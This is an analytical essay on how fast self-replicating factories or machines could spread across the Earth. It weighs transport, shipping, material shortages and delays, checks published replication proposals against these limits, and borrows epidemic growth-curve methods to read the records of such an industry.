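About 70% of the Earth is ocean. If a replicator uses only land, it has about 150 million square kilometres to cover, which takes 27.2 doublings, 1.7 fewer than the whole surface would take. An industry that doubles every year would cover the land in 27 years instead of 29, as long as ships can carry its copies overseas.

Oceans matter much more to an industry that can only spread from its edge, because it can't leave the landmass where it started unless ships carry seeds across. If ships land one early seed on every continent and large island, the time depends on the longest distance the industry must spread over land from any seed. If that distance is 10,000 kilometres, the total is about 160 years, roughly half the figure for a smooth sphere.

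Ice covers about a tenth of the land, and leaving it out removes only 0.15 of a doubling. Mountains delay the ground directly behind them, but the frontier soon closes up beyond them. If a straight frontier meets an impassable range 2,000 kilometres long, it has to go around one end and travel 1,000 kilometres sideways to reach the ground just behind the middle, which takes 14 years at 69 kilometres a year. The frontier reaches a place 2,000 kilometres behind the range only about three years late.

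Slow ground is a more common problem than impassable ground. If the frontier moves at half speed over half its route, it takes 1.5 times as long to arrive. Averaging the two speeds would give 1.33 times, which is too low because the frontier spends more time on the slow ground.

### Ports and ships

How much ports slow the spread depends on what has to pass through them. Suppose an industry as dense as the NASA study's lunar factory, about 8,800 tonnes per square kilometre, covers 100 million square kilometres of land overseas. If every factory there arrives by ship, that is about 880 billion tonnes of cargo, roughly 70 times what the world's ships carried in 2025.

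According to UNCTAD, the world fleet's capacity grew by an average of 5.1% a year from 2005 to 2024. If cargo can grow at that rate and the ships carry only the industry's cargo, the yearly industry outgrows the fleet in year 23. Shipping then limits its spread, and it finishes in about year 38, compared with year 29 on a smooth sphere. The two-week replicator outgrows the fleet within its first year and needs about 31 years, compared with 410 days. An hourly replicator would also take about 31 years, because the fleet's growth would limit it too.

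Seeds remove nearly all of this load. A thousand seeds of one square kilometre each would weigh 8.8 million tonnes in total, about as much as world sea trade carries in six hours. Ports then matter mainly because they add delay. For the two-week replicator with a 30-day delay, each extra day in port adds about 12 days to the total time, because it lengthens each of the 28.9 doublings.

### Uneven materials

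A shortage of one material can lengthen the doubling time. Freitas compared the elements in published designs for microscopic robots with those in living matter and in rock. Sulphur was the scarcest relative to need, and waiting for enough of it could make replication up to 41 times slower. He expects other designs could avoid some of these shortages, so the factor of 41 is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

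A delay of that size matters less if transport already limits the replicator. If the hourly replicator travels by aircraft, a 41-fold longer doubling time raises its total time from 44 hours to 49 days, or 27 times as long. If it travels by ship, the total only rises from 33 days to 70, because waiting for ships already took up most of the 33 days.

For an industry, the scarce material is more likely to be copper or nickel, and hauling it farther adds little to a doubling time of one year if there are enough ships. If offspring can go anywhere, the industry can also fill the ground in order from richest to poorest.

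### Human obstruction

One blocked route can greatly disrupt shipping, as happened in 2026. After war between the United States and Iran began on 28 February, daily transits of the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf, fell from 129 to four, according to Arab News. In late November, different counts still put traffic at only 4 to 28 ships a day, compared with 85 to 140 before the war, according to The National's *Shipping review shows further pain ahead* (2026). The Red Sea route was already disrupted. UNCTAD's *Review of Maritime Transport* (2025) put tonnage through the Suez Canal about 70% below its 2023 level.

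World sea trade nevertheless held steady in tonnage. PortNews' *Global seaborne trade growth to grind to a halt in 2026* (2026) forecasts a 1.5% rise in tonne-miles for the year, as ships take longer routes. World Ports' *Trade is steady but average voyage length up 9% since 2018* (2025) reports that the average voyage had already lengthened by 9% between 2018 and 2025. Voyages 9% longer would add about three days to the hourly replicator's 33 days by ship and would not noticeably change the yearly industry's 29 years.

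The total stayed steady even though some regions had large losses. The National reports that some Middle Eastern economies lost up to 65% of their regular container-ship connections in June. A region with only one outlet to the sea could wait much longer than the world average for its first factory.

People might also attack the industry. If they destroy factories at a rate m, the growth rate falls from r to r − m. For the yearly industry, destroying 29% of factories every year halves the growth rate and doubles the covering time to 58 years. Destroying half of them every year stops growth. To have the same effect on the hourly replicator, opponents would have to destroy the same fractions every hour, so they would have to find nearly all of it while it was still small. There is no good way to estimate m in advance, and for any industry that people want to stop, it could matter more than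 every transport limit.

### Which changes matter most

The table shows how much longer each replicator takes when one input changes. The first three rows show why no single input matters most for every replicator.

| Change | Yearly, shipped anywhere (29 years) | Yearly, 100 km rim (300 years) | Two weeks, by ship (410 days) | Hourly, by ship (33 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time twice as long | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times | 1.02 times |
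| Vehicles half as fast | No change | No change | 1.03 times | 2 times |
| 30-day transit delay | 1.05 times | 1.05 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| First seed a thousand times smaller | 1.3 times | 1.03 times | 1.3 times | 1.01 times |
| Every overseas factory comes by ship | 1.3 times | Not applicable | 28 times | 340 times |

If something can carry seeds across the water, then oceans, mountains, ice and detours around a blocked strait change the estimate by at most a factor of two, so an estimator can account for them last.

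The estimate can change by a factor of ten or more because of the rule for where offspring settle, a fleet that has to carry whole factories, a material so scarce that it lengthens the doubling time, or determined human opposition. For the industry that doubles every year, widening the rim from 100 to 1,000 kilometres cuts the time from 300 years to about 50, so knowing roughly how far factories can ship their products improves the estimate more than a precise map of the terrain would.

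### How to find the binding limit

The binding limit at a given size is the one that allows the slowest growth. It can change as the replicator spreads, so the estimator has to identify it more than once.

1. Decide what counts as covered. Fix the area, the density of factories on it and the size of the first seed, and calculate the number of doublings.
2. Find the doubling time with transit delay included. Multiplying it by the number of doublings gives the time without any other limit.
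3. Decide where offspring can settle. If they can settle only near the frontier, estimate the rim width w and calculate the frontier's speed, rw. If this is faster than the vehicles, use the vehicles' speed.
4. Choose a few sizes, such as radii of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 kilometres. At each one, calculate the growth rate that each limit would allow on its own.
5. Do the same for haulage. Compare the tonnage and distance the replicator needs at each size with what the ships, trucks and ports can carry by that date.
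6. Take the lowest growth rate at each size. Work out how long the replicator spends in each stage, and add up the stages.
7. Double each input in turn and repeat the calculation. If the answer hardly moves, that input doesn't need a better estimate.

At a radius of 1,000 kilometres, for example, the yearly industry's doubling time allows a growth rate of 0.69 a year, ship speed allows about 450 a year, and a 100-kilometre rim allows only 0.13 a year. The rim sets the limit by a wide margin, so more accurate figures for ships would not change the estimate. At a radius of 50 kilometres, the whole industry lies within the rim, and the doubling time sets the limit instead.

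### Common errors

The most damaging mistake is to use a vehicle's speed as the speed of the frontier. A cargo ship can reach the far side of the Earth in 32 days, but an industry with a yearly doubling time and a 100-kilometre rim takes 300 years to get there. Its frontier moves about 3,300 times more slowly than its ships, and the two speeds match only after the crossover.

Another mistake is to add together limits that act at the same time. The hourly replicator needs 29 hours to multiply and an aircraft needs 22 hours to reach the far side of the Earth, but the total is 44 hours rather than 51 because much of the multiplying happens while the frontier is moving. The error is larger when ships are scarce. For the yearly industry, adding 29 years of growth to 31 years of shipping gives 60 years, but working stage by stage gives 38. Transit delay belongs in the doubling time, and once it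 is included there, adding the same voyages at the end counts them twice.

Estimators also tend to assume that the industry reaches full density as soon as it arrives somewhere. After ten years, an industry that doubles every year could have one factory in each of 1,000 evenly spaced places, and a map shading every occupied region would show the whole Earth as taken. But the factories would cover only 0.0002% of the surface, with 19 doublings still to go. Assuming full density at the end causes a different error, which mainly affects the shipping estimate. If the industry builds on only a tenth of the land, it needs just 3.3 fewer doublings, but its ships carry nine-tenths less tonnage.

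## Test published estimates for their transport assumptions

Five proposals published between 1980 and 2026 give a doubling time for self-replicating machines. They come from a NASA summer study, from the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt, from Freitas, from Davidson and Hadshar (*The industrial explosion*), and from Binder. Each depends on transporting materials or machines, and the proposals differ widely in how much detail they include about this transport.

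| Proposal | Doubling time | How far growth goes | How things move |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's lunar factory (1980) | 1.4 to 2 calendar years | Output of 4 billion tons a year | Robots carry parts to the edge, or whole factories to distant sites |
| Lackner and Wendt's desert machines (1995) | 3 to 6 months | A million square kilometres or more | Small robots run on tracks that they build |
| Freitas's microscopic replicators (2000) | 100 seconds at the fastest | All living matter | They drift on the wind |
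| Davidson and Hadshar's robots (2025) | About a year at first, later days or weeks | As many robots as the Earth can hold | The calculation contains no distances |
| Binder's industry with free labour (2026) | 1.2 years | Several times the present economy | Fixed delays of one month for equipment and six for structures |

### The lunar factory

In the NASA study, Freitas and Gilbreath assume that a 100-ton seed makes 100 tons of its own parts in a "working year". Their table of results counts each working year as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory on the Moon spends half its time in darkness. According to the text, output could reach a million tons a year within 10 years and 4 billion within 18, but these are working years, equal to 20 and 36 calendar years. Covering the whole Moon by simple doubling would take about 65 calendar years, not the 32 that a one-year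 doubling time suggests.

The one-year replication time is a trial value that the team picked, not a result. (Anyone reusing the study's formulas should also know that one is wrong. It gives the output of N factories as 100 log₂ N tons a year, while the table correctly uses 100 N.)

Both output figures assume that every machine in the factory helps to build each new unit, so parts must reach the building site from all over the disc. The team knew of Taneja and Walsh's argument that enclosed tiles stop doubling, and replied that transport channels could keep the inner units from "starvation". Whether the channels could do this depends on how many vehicles the disc needs.

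The seed includes about one ton of automated transport vehicles. By the time output reaches a million tons a year, the disc has about 12,400 units and a radius of 6.7 kilometres, 111 times the seed's. If vehicles spend all their time driving, each 100-ton unit then needs 111 tons of them. That figure is probably too high, because loading takes no longer in a big factory than in a small one. If the seed's vehicles spend nine-tenths of their time loading and unloading, each unit in the larger disc needs only 12 tons of vehicles, which is probably manageable.

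At 4 billion tons a year, the disc has a radius of 364 kilometres. Even with the same allowance for loading, each 100-ton unit would need about 600 tons of vehicles. Railways or conveyors would reduce this, but the seed doesn't include them. Therefore, a single disc could plausibly reach the first figure but not the second.

The second figure is still possible if the factory sends out complete copies. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who describe the same design, suggest sending replicas to remote areas to open up more ground or to protect against local depletion and accidents. The 37 million units needed for 4 billion tons a year would stand about a kilometre apart across the Moon, and hauls would stay short because each unit would dig its own soil.

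The study's other layout already consists of separate factories. In one version, each factory builds three copies one after another and then stops, which gives 326 factories after nine cycles, compared with 512 if copying were unlimited. Stopping after three copies lengthens the doubling time by only about 14%, if the newest factories can get their copies past the older ones to empty ground.

Imports from Earth would be a more serious problem. Earlier studies of space manufacturing concluded that a lunar plant could make 90 to 96% of what it needed. The rest, which the team calls "vitamin parts", would include electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. If 4% of every new unit came from Earth, a factory that made a million tons a year would have to import about 40,000 tons annually. That would take about 1,600 Apollo missions a year, based on the team's very rough estimate that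 four missions could carry 100 tons. The growth figures therefore require a factory that makes all of its own parts, including chips.

Freitas and Zachary say that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy is unknown. They cite Criswell's estimate that the smallest workable chemical plant of the type they chose would weigh about a tonne. The seed contains two such plants of 1,250 kilograms each, so it could shrink by only about a fifth before the plants needed a new design.

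### Desert machines that run on tracks

Lackner and Wendt's plan is the closest of the five to an industry that spreads over the Earth's surface. Small robots called auxons would scrape up desert soil, separate it in ovens into metals and silicon, and turn these into solar panels and more auxons. According to Freitas and Merkle, the mobile robots would be 10 to 30 centimetres in size, with about one for every 10 square metres.

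The auxons would run only on an electrified grid of ceramic track, with lines a metre apart, and kilns within the grid would make the new track. Because an auxon couldn't leave the grid, the colony could expand only at its edge, much like a bacterial colony on agar.

In *Robot, Build Thyself*, a magazine account of the project, Bass writes that a colony the size of a football field could cover the continent in ten years if it doubled every six months. That is only twenty doublings, which would bring the colony to about 5,600 square kilometres. Covering North America's 25 million square kilometres would take 32 doublings, or 16 years. To do it in ten years, the colony would have to double in just under four months, which is within the three to six months that Freitas and Merkle report.

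Even the 16-year figure assumes that robots deep inside the colony keep contributing to growth at the edge. Once the ground around a kiln has its track, the kiln's output adds to the colony's spread only if auxons carry it to the frontier. The table shows the effect of limiting how far auxons carry this output, with a doubling time of six months.

| Distance from which auxons supply the edge | Time to cover 1 million km² | Time to cover North America |
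|---|---|---|
| Any distance | 14 years | 16 years |
| 100 km | 15 years | 31 years |
| 10 km | 48 years | 210 years |

A million square kilometres is the more important target, since Bass reports that a colony of that size could produce 25 times the world's electricity output at the time. The colony can reach that size nearly on schedule if loaded auxons routinely travel 100 kilometres. That seems possible, as a robot moving at walking pace would need about a day. If each auxon stays within a few kilometres of where it started, the colony will miss the schedule.

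The tracks would have plenty of room for the robots themselves. If new auxons came from all over a colony of a million square kilometres, four or five an hour would cross each metre of the frontier, and each metre has one line of track. Moving panels and ceramic would take additional trips, probably many more.

Bass also describes colonies spreading inland from the coasts and across part of the Sahara. Since auxons can't leave their tracks, people would have to carry a founding colony to each place. That would work well, but it would make the spread depend on outside ships and trucks.

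The plan keeps haulage low by using local soil. Bass writes that ordinary dirt contains nearly every element industry needs, and that a system with plenty of energy can process more dirt to get the elements present in low concentrations. This is reasonable for iron, which makes up about 5% of dirt compared with 30% of a good ore, but wrong for copper, because extracting copper from common rock takes hundreds of times as much energy as extracting it from ore.

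Lackner and Wendt seem to have recognized the difficulty, because they wanted most of the system to consist of common elements. But Freitas and Merkle point out that the proposal doesn't specify what the auxons contain. Aluminium could replace copper in the wiring, but any rarer elements the auxons need would have to come from outside the desert, in amounts that double each time the colony does.

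### Microscopic replicators on the wind

Freitas treats dispersal speed as a separate limit on microscopic robots that consume living matter. His other limits include their need for energy and chemical elements, the heat they give off, the resistance of ecosystems, and people's readiness to stop them. His fastest plausible replicator copies itself in about 100 seconds and could in theory consume the entire biosphere in about 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours.

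*Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* reaches a similar figure by counting doublings. It estimates that one robot would have to make 10³⁴ copies of itself to replace all living matter, which takes 113 doublings, or about three hours. But its inputs, 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms in living things and a million in each robot, give 10³⁹ copies. Correcting this hundred-thousand-fold error adds only 17 doublings, or about half an hour.

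Leaving out distance is a far bigger mistake. At 10 metres a second, the wind speed Freitas uses, a robot drifts 100 kilometres in 10,000 seconds. Growth from a single release would stop being exponential at a radius of only 2.9 kilometres. To finish in three hours, the robots would have to start from about 16,000 evenly spaced places at once. Starting from one place, they would take about 30 days by Freitas's wind calculation, roughly 260 times as long. The three-hour figure is therefore a limit set by copying alone, and is very little help in estimating how fast an accidental release could spread.

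Heat is a separate limit and may well be the tighter one. Freitas assumes that the chemical work of making replicators takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram. A population that doubles every 100 seconds would then use about 700 kilowatts per kilogram of robots, nearly all of which would end up as heat. One that doubles once a day would use only 0.8 kilowatts per kilogram.

Wind also matters less when growth is slower. At 10 metres a second, wind limits a spreading population before it has covered half the Earth only if the population doubles in less than about five days. Weak north-south winds raise that threshold, but a replicator that takes months to double would probably have time to drift almost anywhere the air carries it.

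### Robots that double faster and faster

*The industrial explosion* uses two methods to estimate how soon robots could double their numbers. The first compares the value US manufacturing adds each year with the value of its physical capital, which is about twice as large. This suggests that factories could double in about two years. The essay then allows for round-the-clock operation and better management by AI, and arrives at a year or less. Strictly, two years is a payback time. If all the output were reinvested as it appeared, the doubling time would be about 1.4 years.

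The second method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot takes to earn back its cost. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. But the industry would also have to build the factories that make the robots, and building them quickly costs more. With these costs and cheaper labour included, the estimate is again about a year.

Neither method has a term for distance. This omission hardly matters when the doubling time is one year, because a month in transit would lengthen the doubling time by about 5%. The estimate still assumes that robots or their products can reach any empty site.

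The essay's figures for later, faster growth are much more sensitive to transport. It estimates that the number of robots will double between one and five times for each doubling of the growth rate. It bases its upper bound on speed on animals such as rats, which can double their numbers in about six weeks, and fruit flies, which can do so in days. A rough calculation in the essay suggests that doubling times could fall below a day before the Earth ran out of room for robots.

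The next table applies the delay equation to doubling times of this kind.

| Doubling time without delay | With a 3-day delay | With a 10-day delay | With a 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 44 days | 48 days | 60 days |
| 1 week | 9 days | 12 days | 20 days |
| 1 day | 2.4 days | 4.6 days | 9.3 days |

A doubling time of weeks is possible even with a month's delay. A doubling time of a few days is possible only if nearly everything travels and starts work within a few days, which rules out long sea voyages for heavy inputs. An industry that doubled daily and spread by ship would reach its crossover with just 2% of the Earth covered, so it would stop doubling daily well before it ran out of room.

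Robots may run out of room sooner than the essay suggests. Suppose growth begins with a million robots, and their number doubles in the first year. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the robots, the doubling time reaches one day when there is one robot for every three square metres of land. If it takes five doublings, the slow end of the essay's range, reaching a one-day doubling time would require tens of thousands of robots on every square metre. Daily doubling therefore depends on fast learning or on robots far smaller than today's.

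### An economy with delays but no map

Binder includes delay explicitly. His first estimate starts with the growth rate under free labour, then allows for the cost of robots and computing, poorer ores, a switch away from fossil fuels, and time lags. With lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures, he gets a growth rate of 0.59 a year, or a doubling time of 1.2 years. This assumes factories run as hard as they could in a national emergency. Running them every hour of the week would raise the rate to 0.95 a year.

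The one-month equipment lag has to cover transport, installation and testing. That may be too short for an industry that imports a lot by sea, but a longer lag would slow growth only slightly. Binder says that structures and other capital carry roughly equal weight in the fastest-growing economy. If so, the delay equation implies that lengthening the equipment lag from one month to three would lower the growth rate from 0.59 to about 0.57.

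His six months for structures is probably too long. He expects robot crews working around the clock to build a factory in three to six months, so the average wait would be two or three months at most.

The model also includes freight, since its underlying tables cover every industry, and Binder adds public highways to the capital that industry needs. The model doesn't account for changes in distance or for foreign trade. It treats imported goods as if the United States made them, so ships play a smaller part than they would in reality.

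This weakness is unlikely to overturn the result. Binder's industry grows out of an economy that already spans a continent, not from a small colony that has to push out a frontier, and its first few doublings could take place beside existing roads and ports. Hauls within a country that size can't become many times longer. But ports and merchant ships would have to start doubling along with everything else, and the world fleet currently takes about 20 years to double.

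Consumption slows growth more than any plausible transport delay does. In Binder's example, if people consume part of the output instead of reinvesting it, the growth rate falls from 0.59 to 0.32 a year and the doubling time rises to about 2.2 years.

Binder revised the estimate in May 2026 with more realistic figures for robots and computing, which lowered the growth rates moderately. In a second part, he finds that the US economy would need several years to shift from services and consumer goods to the machinery and metals that grow fastest. That shift comes before the yearly doubling begins, so a forecast of dates has to add it. (His solar system that reproduces in weeks comes from a later part of the series and faces much tighter limits on delay.)

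### Slow mines and permits

A new mine may need years of permits and construction before it produces anything. The delay equation applies to this wait as well as to transport, because both tie up investment in the same way. If all structures in Binder's estimate took two years to start work instead of six months, the doubling time would rise from 1.2 years to about 1.6.

A long delay in a small part of the industry can slow growth more than that. Binder puts mining at roughly 4% of the investment supply chain. Suppose this 4% of the capital takes ten years to start work and the rest keeps his original lags. By the same rough method, the doubling time rises to 2.1 years. At that pace, the economy grows 27-fold in ten years, so mining projects begun today would have to be large enough to supply an economy 27 times today's size.

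In reply to worries about mining, Binder calculates that poorer deposits of copper, nickel and other metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. This answers the objection that good ore will run out, but not that new mines open slowly. Expanding existing mines, which already have permits and roads, would help for a while. Transport matters here mainly because the industry can expand only existing mines, however far away they are.

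### Chip supply

Several readers of Binder's estimate suspect that the most advanced computer chips would hold growth back. One doubted that extra spending could make up for the long lead times of such a complex industry, and thought the shortage might appear only after several doublings. Binder answered that chips are a small share of physical capital and that the industry could allow for long lead times by building more capacity in advance. He also said he hadn't studied the question in detail, and that a chip shortage might not show up in his tables because they count chips within a larger sector.

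Building in advance works only if planners know how many chips they will need and the chip industry's own suppliers can expand as well. Another reader suggested that older types of chip, which are easier to produce in quantity, could partly solve this. Chips weigh little and can go by air, so haulage is hardly a constraint, but a colony without its own chip plant can still grow no faster than its chip deliveries. A large stockpile would allow several doublings, but each doubling needs as many chips as all the earlier ones put together.

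### Do tiny machines need ready-made food?

*The industrial explosion* argues that small machines can reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface for their mass and so can take in materials faster. Freitas and Merkle plot replication time against mass, and several proposed machines lie close to a line on which time rises as the fourth root of mass. This is weak support for the argument, because the lunar factory has 5,000 times the mass of an auxon and should take 8.4 times as long to copy itself by that rule, but in the designs it takes only 2.6 times as long. These times are also designers' assumptions, and the lunar one was a round number.

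Living things are better evidence, but the fastest of them, such as bacteria in broth, fruit flies and rats, get both energy and complex molecules from food that other organisms have made. A machine that starts from rock or air has to collect its own energy and make every molecule itself. At Freitas's 100 megajoules per kilogram, doubling every 100 seconds on sunlight alone would require at least 700 square metres of full sun for each kilogram of machine, even if it wasted none of the light. Spread over that area, the machine would be about a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

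Freitas considered a replicator that needs no living matter, the "aerovore", which would build itself entirely from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen taken from the air. Finney (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, accepts that it could copy itself fairly quickly if it worked, but doubts that anyone could build one, because most larger replicator designs also need metals or other heavier elements.

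The argument about food is therefore mainly about energy and chemistry, but what a replicator feeds on also affects where it can spread. One that consumes living matter can multiply in a forest but not in a desert or on an ice sheet, so bare ground could stop its frontier unless wind carried some copies across. An aerovore could get its materials from the air wherever it drifted, so it would need no haulage. A machine that needed even a little metal would have to stay near a source or have the metal delivered.

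## Recognise the shift in growth records

Once a replicating industry exists, yearly counts of its factories are better evidence of how it grows than its designers' assumptions. Analysts can use the counts to tell whether growth is still exponential and, if it isn't, roughly what law it follows, but they need other evidence to explain why growth slowed.

### One series on different axes

Suppose an industry starts with one factory and doubles every year for five years. Its frontier then reaches top speed, and the number of factories grows with the square of time.

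| Year | Factories | Ratio to the year before | Doublings so far | Square root of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.00 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.00 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.00 | 5 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 58 | 1.81 | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| 7 | 92 | 1.59 | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 133 | 1.45 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 9 | 182 | 1.37 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
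| 10 | 239 | 1.31 | 7.9 | 15.5 |

The shift is hard to see on ordinary axes because the industry adds more factories every year both before and after it. On semi-logarithmic axes, where each doubling takes up the same height, the points follow a straight line until year 5 and then curve below it.

When both axes are logarithmic, growth as a power of time plots as a straight line whose slope is the power. This works only if the analyst counts time from the point where the power law extrapolates back to zero, which is about year 2.1 for the square law in the example. An analyst who counts from year 0 instead gets a slope of 2.8 between years 6 and 10, and may well conclude that growth is cubic. The exponential years curve upward on these axes, but a few points from them can also look like a power law.

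Plotting the square root of the count avoids the problem of the starting date. From year 5 the square root rises by about 2 every year, whichever starting date is used. But the analyst has to guess the power of the growth first to know which root to plot.

### Fit the exponent

Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2015), in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase*, use one equation for all of these kinds of growth:

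dC/dt = rCᵖ

Here C is the cumulative number of cases, or of factories built, and p lies between 0 and 1. When p is 1, r is the usual growth rate. The units of r depend on p, so values of r from records with different p aren't comparable.

For surface-limited growth, p comes from geometry. A disc's edge is proportional to the square root of its area, so p is 1/2. A ball's surface is proportional to its volume to the power 2/3, so p is 2/3. For any p below 1, the solution is

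C = (rt/m + A)ᵐ, where m = 1/(1 − p)

and A depends on the starting number.

| p | Growth | Time to the next doubling, once the law has run for a long time t | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exponential | Constant | Copies that can settle anywhere |
| 2/3 | Cubic | 0.26t | A ball that grows at its surface |
| 1/2 | Quadratic | 0.41t | A disc that grows at its edge |
| 0 | Linear | t | One plant that builds every unit at a steady pace |

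A quick way to estimate p is to plot the number of factories added each year against the number that exist, on logarithmic axes. The slope is p, whatever the starting date. In the invented series, the slope is 1 for the first five years and about 0.5 for the last five. A single line through all ten years has a slope of 0.8, which implies that the industry grew as the fifth power of time, though it never did. Fitting overlapping stretches of the record is better because it shows whether p falls.

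For a more careful estimate, Viboud and colleagues use least squares to fit r and p together to the number of new cases in each period. They then simulate 200 noisy versions of the best curve, refit each one to get a 95% range, and test whether the fit is significantly better than one with p fixed at 1. *GrowthPredict* (Chowell, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2024) describes a software toolbox for fitting this model and similar ones.

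Viboud and colleagues applied the method to 20 disease outbreaks and found an average p of 0.61. Influenza in San Francisco in 1918 had a p of 0.98, which is close to exponential growth, while Ebola in the Liberian district of Bomi in 2014 had a p of 0.14. *Local Quasi-Exponential Growth Models* (2025) applies a version of the model to tumours in mice.

Small errors in p can greatly change a forecast. With r at 1.5 per day and five cases at the start, raising p from 0.46 to 0.62 makes the total after 30 days about five times as large. The 95% range for Ebola in Montserrado, another Liberian district, runs from 0.46 to 0.77. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues, 2025) proves that perfect counts of new cases would determine both r and p. But estimating p requires measuring how sharply the rate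 of new cases is bending, and the noise in real counts easily hides this.

### Cubic growth without a map

Colgate, Stanley and colleagues (1989) found that the cumulative number of AIDS cases in the United States had grown as the cube of time. Their formula is

A = 174.6 (t − 1981.2)³ + 340

where t is the date in years. It matches the official counts from mid-1982 to early 1987 to within 2%, and gives about 39,000 cases at the end of that period. If cases had doubled every six months from mid-1982, there would have been more than 500,000.

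Colgate and colleagues explain the cubic growth of AIDS by who has sex with whom. They assume that people mostly choose partners whose behaviour is about as risky as their own, and that the number of people at a given level of risk falls as the inverse cube of that level, so there are eight times as many people at half the risk. The virus first fills the small group at highest risk, where it spreads fastest, then moves to larger groups where it spreads more slowly. The frontier in this model moves from riskier to less risky behaviour, not outward through space like the surface of a growing ball.

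Colgate and colleagues rule out public caution as the reason growth in cases slowed in the early years, though many people at the time believed it was. People who fell ill in the early and mid-1980s had mostly caught the virus years before, when few knew of the danger. The long and variable delay between infection and illness can't explain the cubic curve either, because delayed exponential growth is still exponential after a short initial period.

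Their own explanation is less secure because it rests on an assumed pattern of mixing and on thin data about sexual behaviour, some of it from 1948. In *Polynomial epidemics and clustering in contact networks*, Szendrői and Csányi propose clustering instead. They point out that growth as a power of time means each patient infects close to one other person on average, since clearly more would make growth exponential and clearly fewer would make the epidemic die out. Clustering can bring the average down to one because a patient's partners are often each other's partners too, so many of them already have the virus. They suggest that detailed records of who infected whom could distinguish between the two explanations.

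### A square law from containment

*Effective containment explains subexponential growth in recent confirmed COVID-19 cases in China* (Maier and Brockmann, 2020) reports powers close to 2 in a much faster epidemic. In Hubei, where the outbreak began, confirmed cases rose as time to the power 2.3 between 24 January and 9 February 2020, after a short exponential phase. In the other badly affected provinces the power was typically about 2.1, though it ranged from 1.45 in Chongqing to 2.75 in Jiangxi.

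Maier and Brockmann reproduce this growth with a model that has no geography, even though it looks like a frontier crossing a map. They start from a standard model in which everyone can meet everyone else, then add the effects of quarantine and of curfews and closures. Quarantining patients would by itself slow growth but leave it exponential. Curfews and closures also keep healthy people from meeting others. If this happens about as fast as patients recover, too few people are left for the virus to infect, and growth falls below exponential.

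The model's good fit is weak evidence, since a wide range of settings gives similar curves. Its predictions from data before 12 February are stronger evidence, because they came within 4% of the final count in Hubei, excluding a batch of cases added under a new definition, and within 7% elsewhere. The outbreak also stopped after infecting a small fraction of the population, whereas an unhindered frontier would have kept moving. Maier and Brockmann still don't rule out other contributing factors.

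Brandenburg (2020), in *Piecewise quadratic growth during the 2019 novel coronavirus epidemic*, proposes that the epidemic spread along a frontier. The square root of the number of deaths worldwide rose in a nearly straight line for about 30 days from late January. But by Brandenburg's rough inputs, a geographical frontier would have had to move about 2,000 kilometres a day. He allows that the frontier may be social instead, which is more plausible.

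Other curves fit the Chinese records too, so a good fit to a square law doesn't even establish that growth followed one. Zou, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Outbreak analysis with a logistic growth model shows COVID-19 suppression dynamics*, use a logistic curve, which starts exponential and then levels off. *Generalized logistic growth modeling of the COVID-19 outbreak* shows that outside Hubei the daily growth rate fell by about 15% a day for three weeks.

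### Tests that separate the causes

A replicating industry could produce a similar curve for at least four reasons. Its frontier may have reached top speed. It may depend on a central hub, which also leads to a square law. Its contacts may be clustered, for example if owners offer new factories only to a circle of business partners who soon all have one. Or people may be deliberately holding it back. For each pair of explanations, the table gives an observation that would help to tell them apart.

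| Possible causes | What to observe | How to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier or hub | Mean haul | It keeps rising if a hub supplies everything; it can stay constant behind a frontier with a narrow rim |
| Frontier or clustered contacts | Where new factories appear | A frontier adds them at the edge of the occupied area; clustering adds them wherever existing owners have partners |
| Frontier or restraint | When each colony slowed | A frontier slows colonies at the same size on different dates; a general restriction slows them on the same date at different sizes |
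| Hub or clustered contacts | Effect of opening a second hub | Growth speeds up if long hauls were the limit, and hardly changes if contacts were |
| Hub or restraint | Idle capacity | Under restraint, factories and vehicles stand idle; with a hub, both are busy, and transport takes a growing share of output |
| Clustered contacts or restraint | Attempts to place new factories | With clustering, attempts continue but more of them reach owners who already have one; under restraint, there are fewer attempts |

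An industry supplied from a hub also expands at its edge, so the location of new factories isn't enough to tell a frontier from a hub. Several causes may act at once, so evidence for one doesn't exclude the others.

Timing is often the easiest test to apply to old records. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2015) used it in *The Western Africa Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* for Gueckedou, the Guinean district where the epidemic began. Growth there had fallen below exponential before anyone notified the World Health Organization, so official control measures can't have caused the early slowdown.

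### How records mislead

A square law and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart in a short series. If they start and end at the same points, they differ by at most 3% over one doubling, 13% over two and 30% over three. If counts are uncertain by 10%, an analyst needs at least two doublings, and preferably three, to distinguish them. The AIDS record covers almost six doublings.

Even in a longer series, the exponent is sensitive to the assumed start time. Outside Hubei, cases rose from 60 to 6,000 in 12 days. An exponent of 1.9 fits those two counts if growth started about a day before the first one. If it started two days earlier than that, the exponent would have to be nearly 3.

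**Changing detection.** Missing a constant share of cases leaves p unchanged, as Viboud and colleagues note, but a change in that share distorts the growth record. If inspectors find 20% of an industry's factories at first and 80% later, the record will show two doublings that never happened. On 12 February 2020, a new case definition added about 15,000 COVID-19 cases in Hubei in one day, compared with about 1,500 new cases the day before. Colgate and colleagues ended their series in early 1987 because the official definition of AIDS changed that year, and the typical reporting delay then grew from three months to about two years.

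A second measure can reveal such changes. Brandenburg used deaths because the number of known infections depends on how many people get tested. For an industry, electricity use or ore shipments could be used to check the number of factories.

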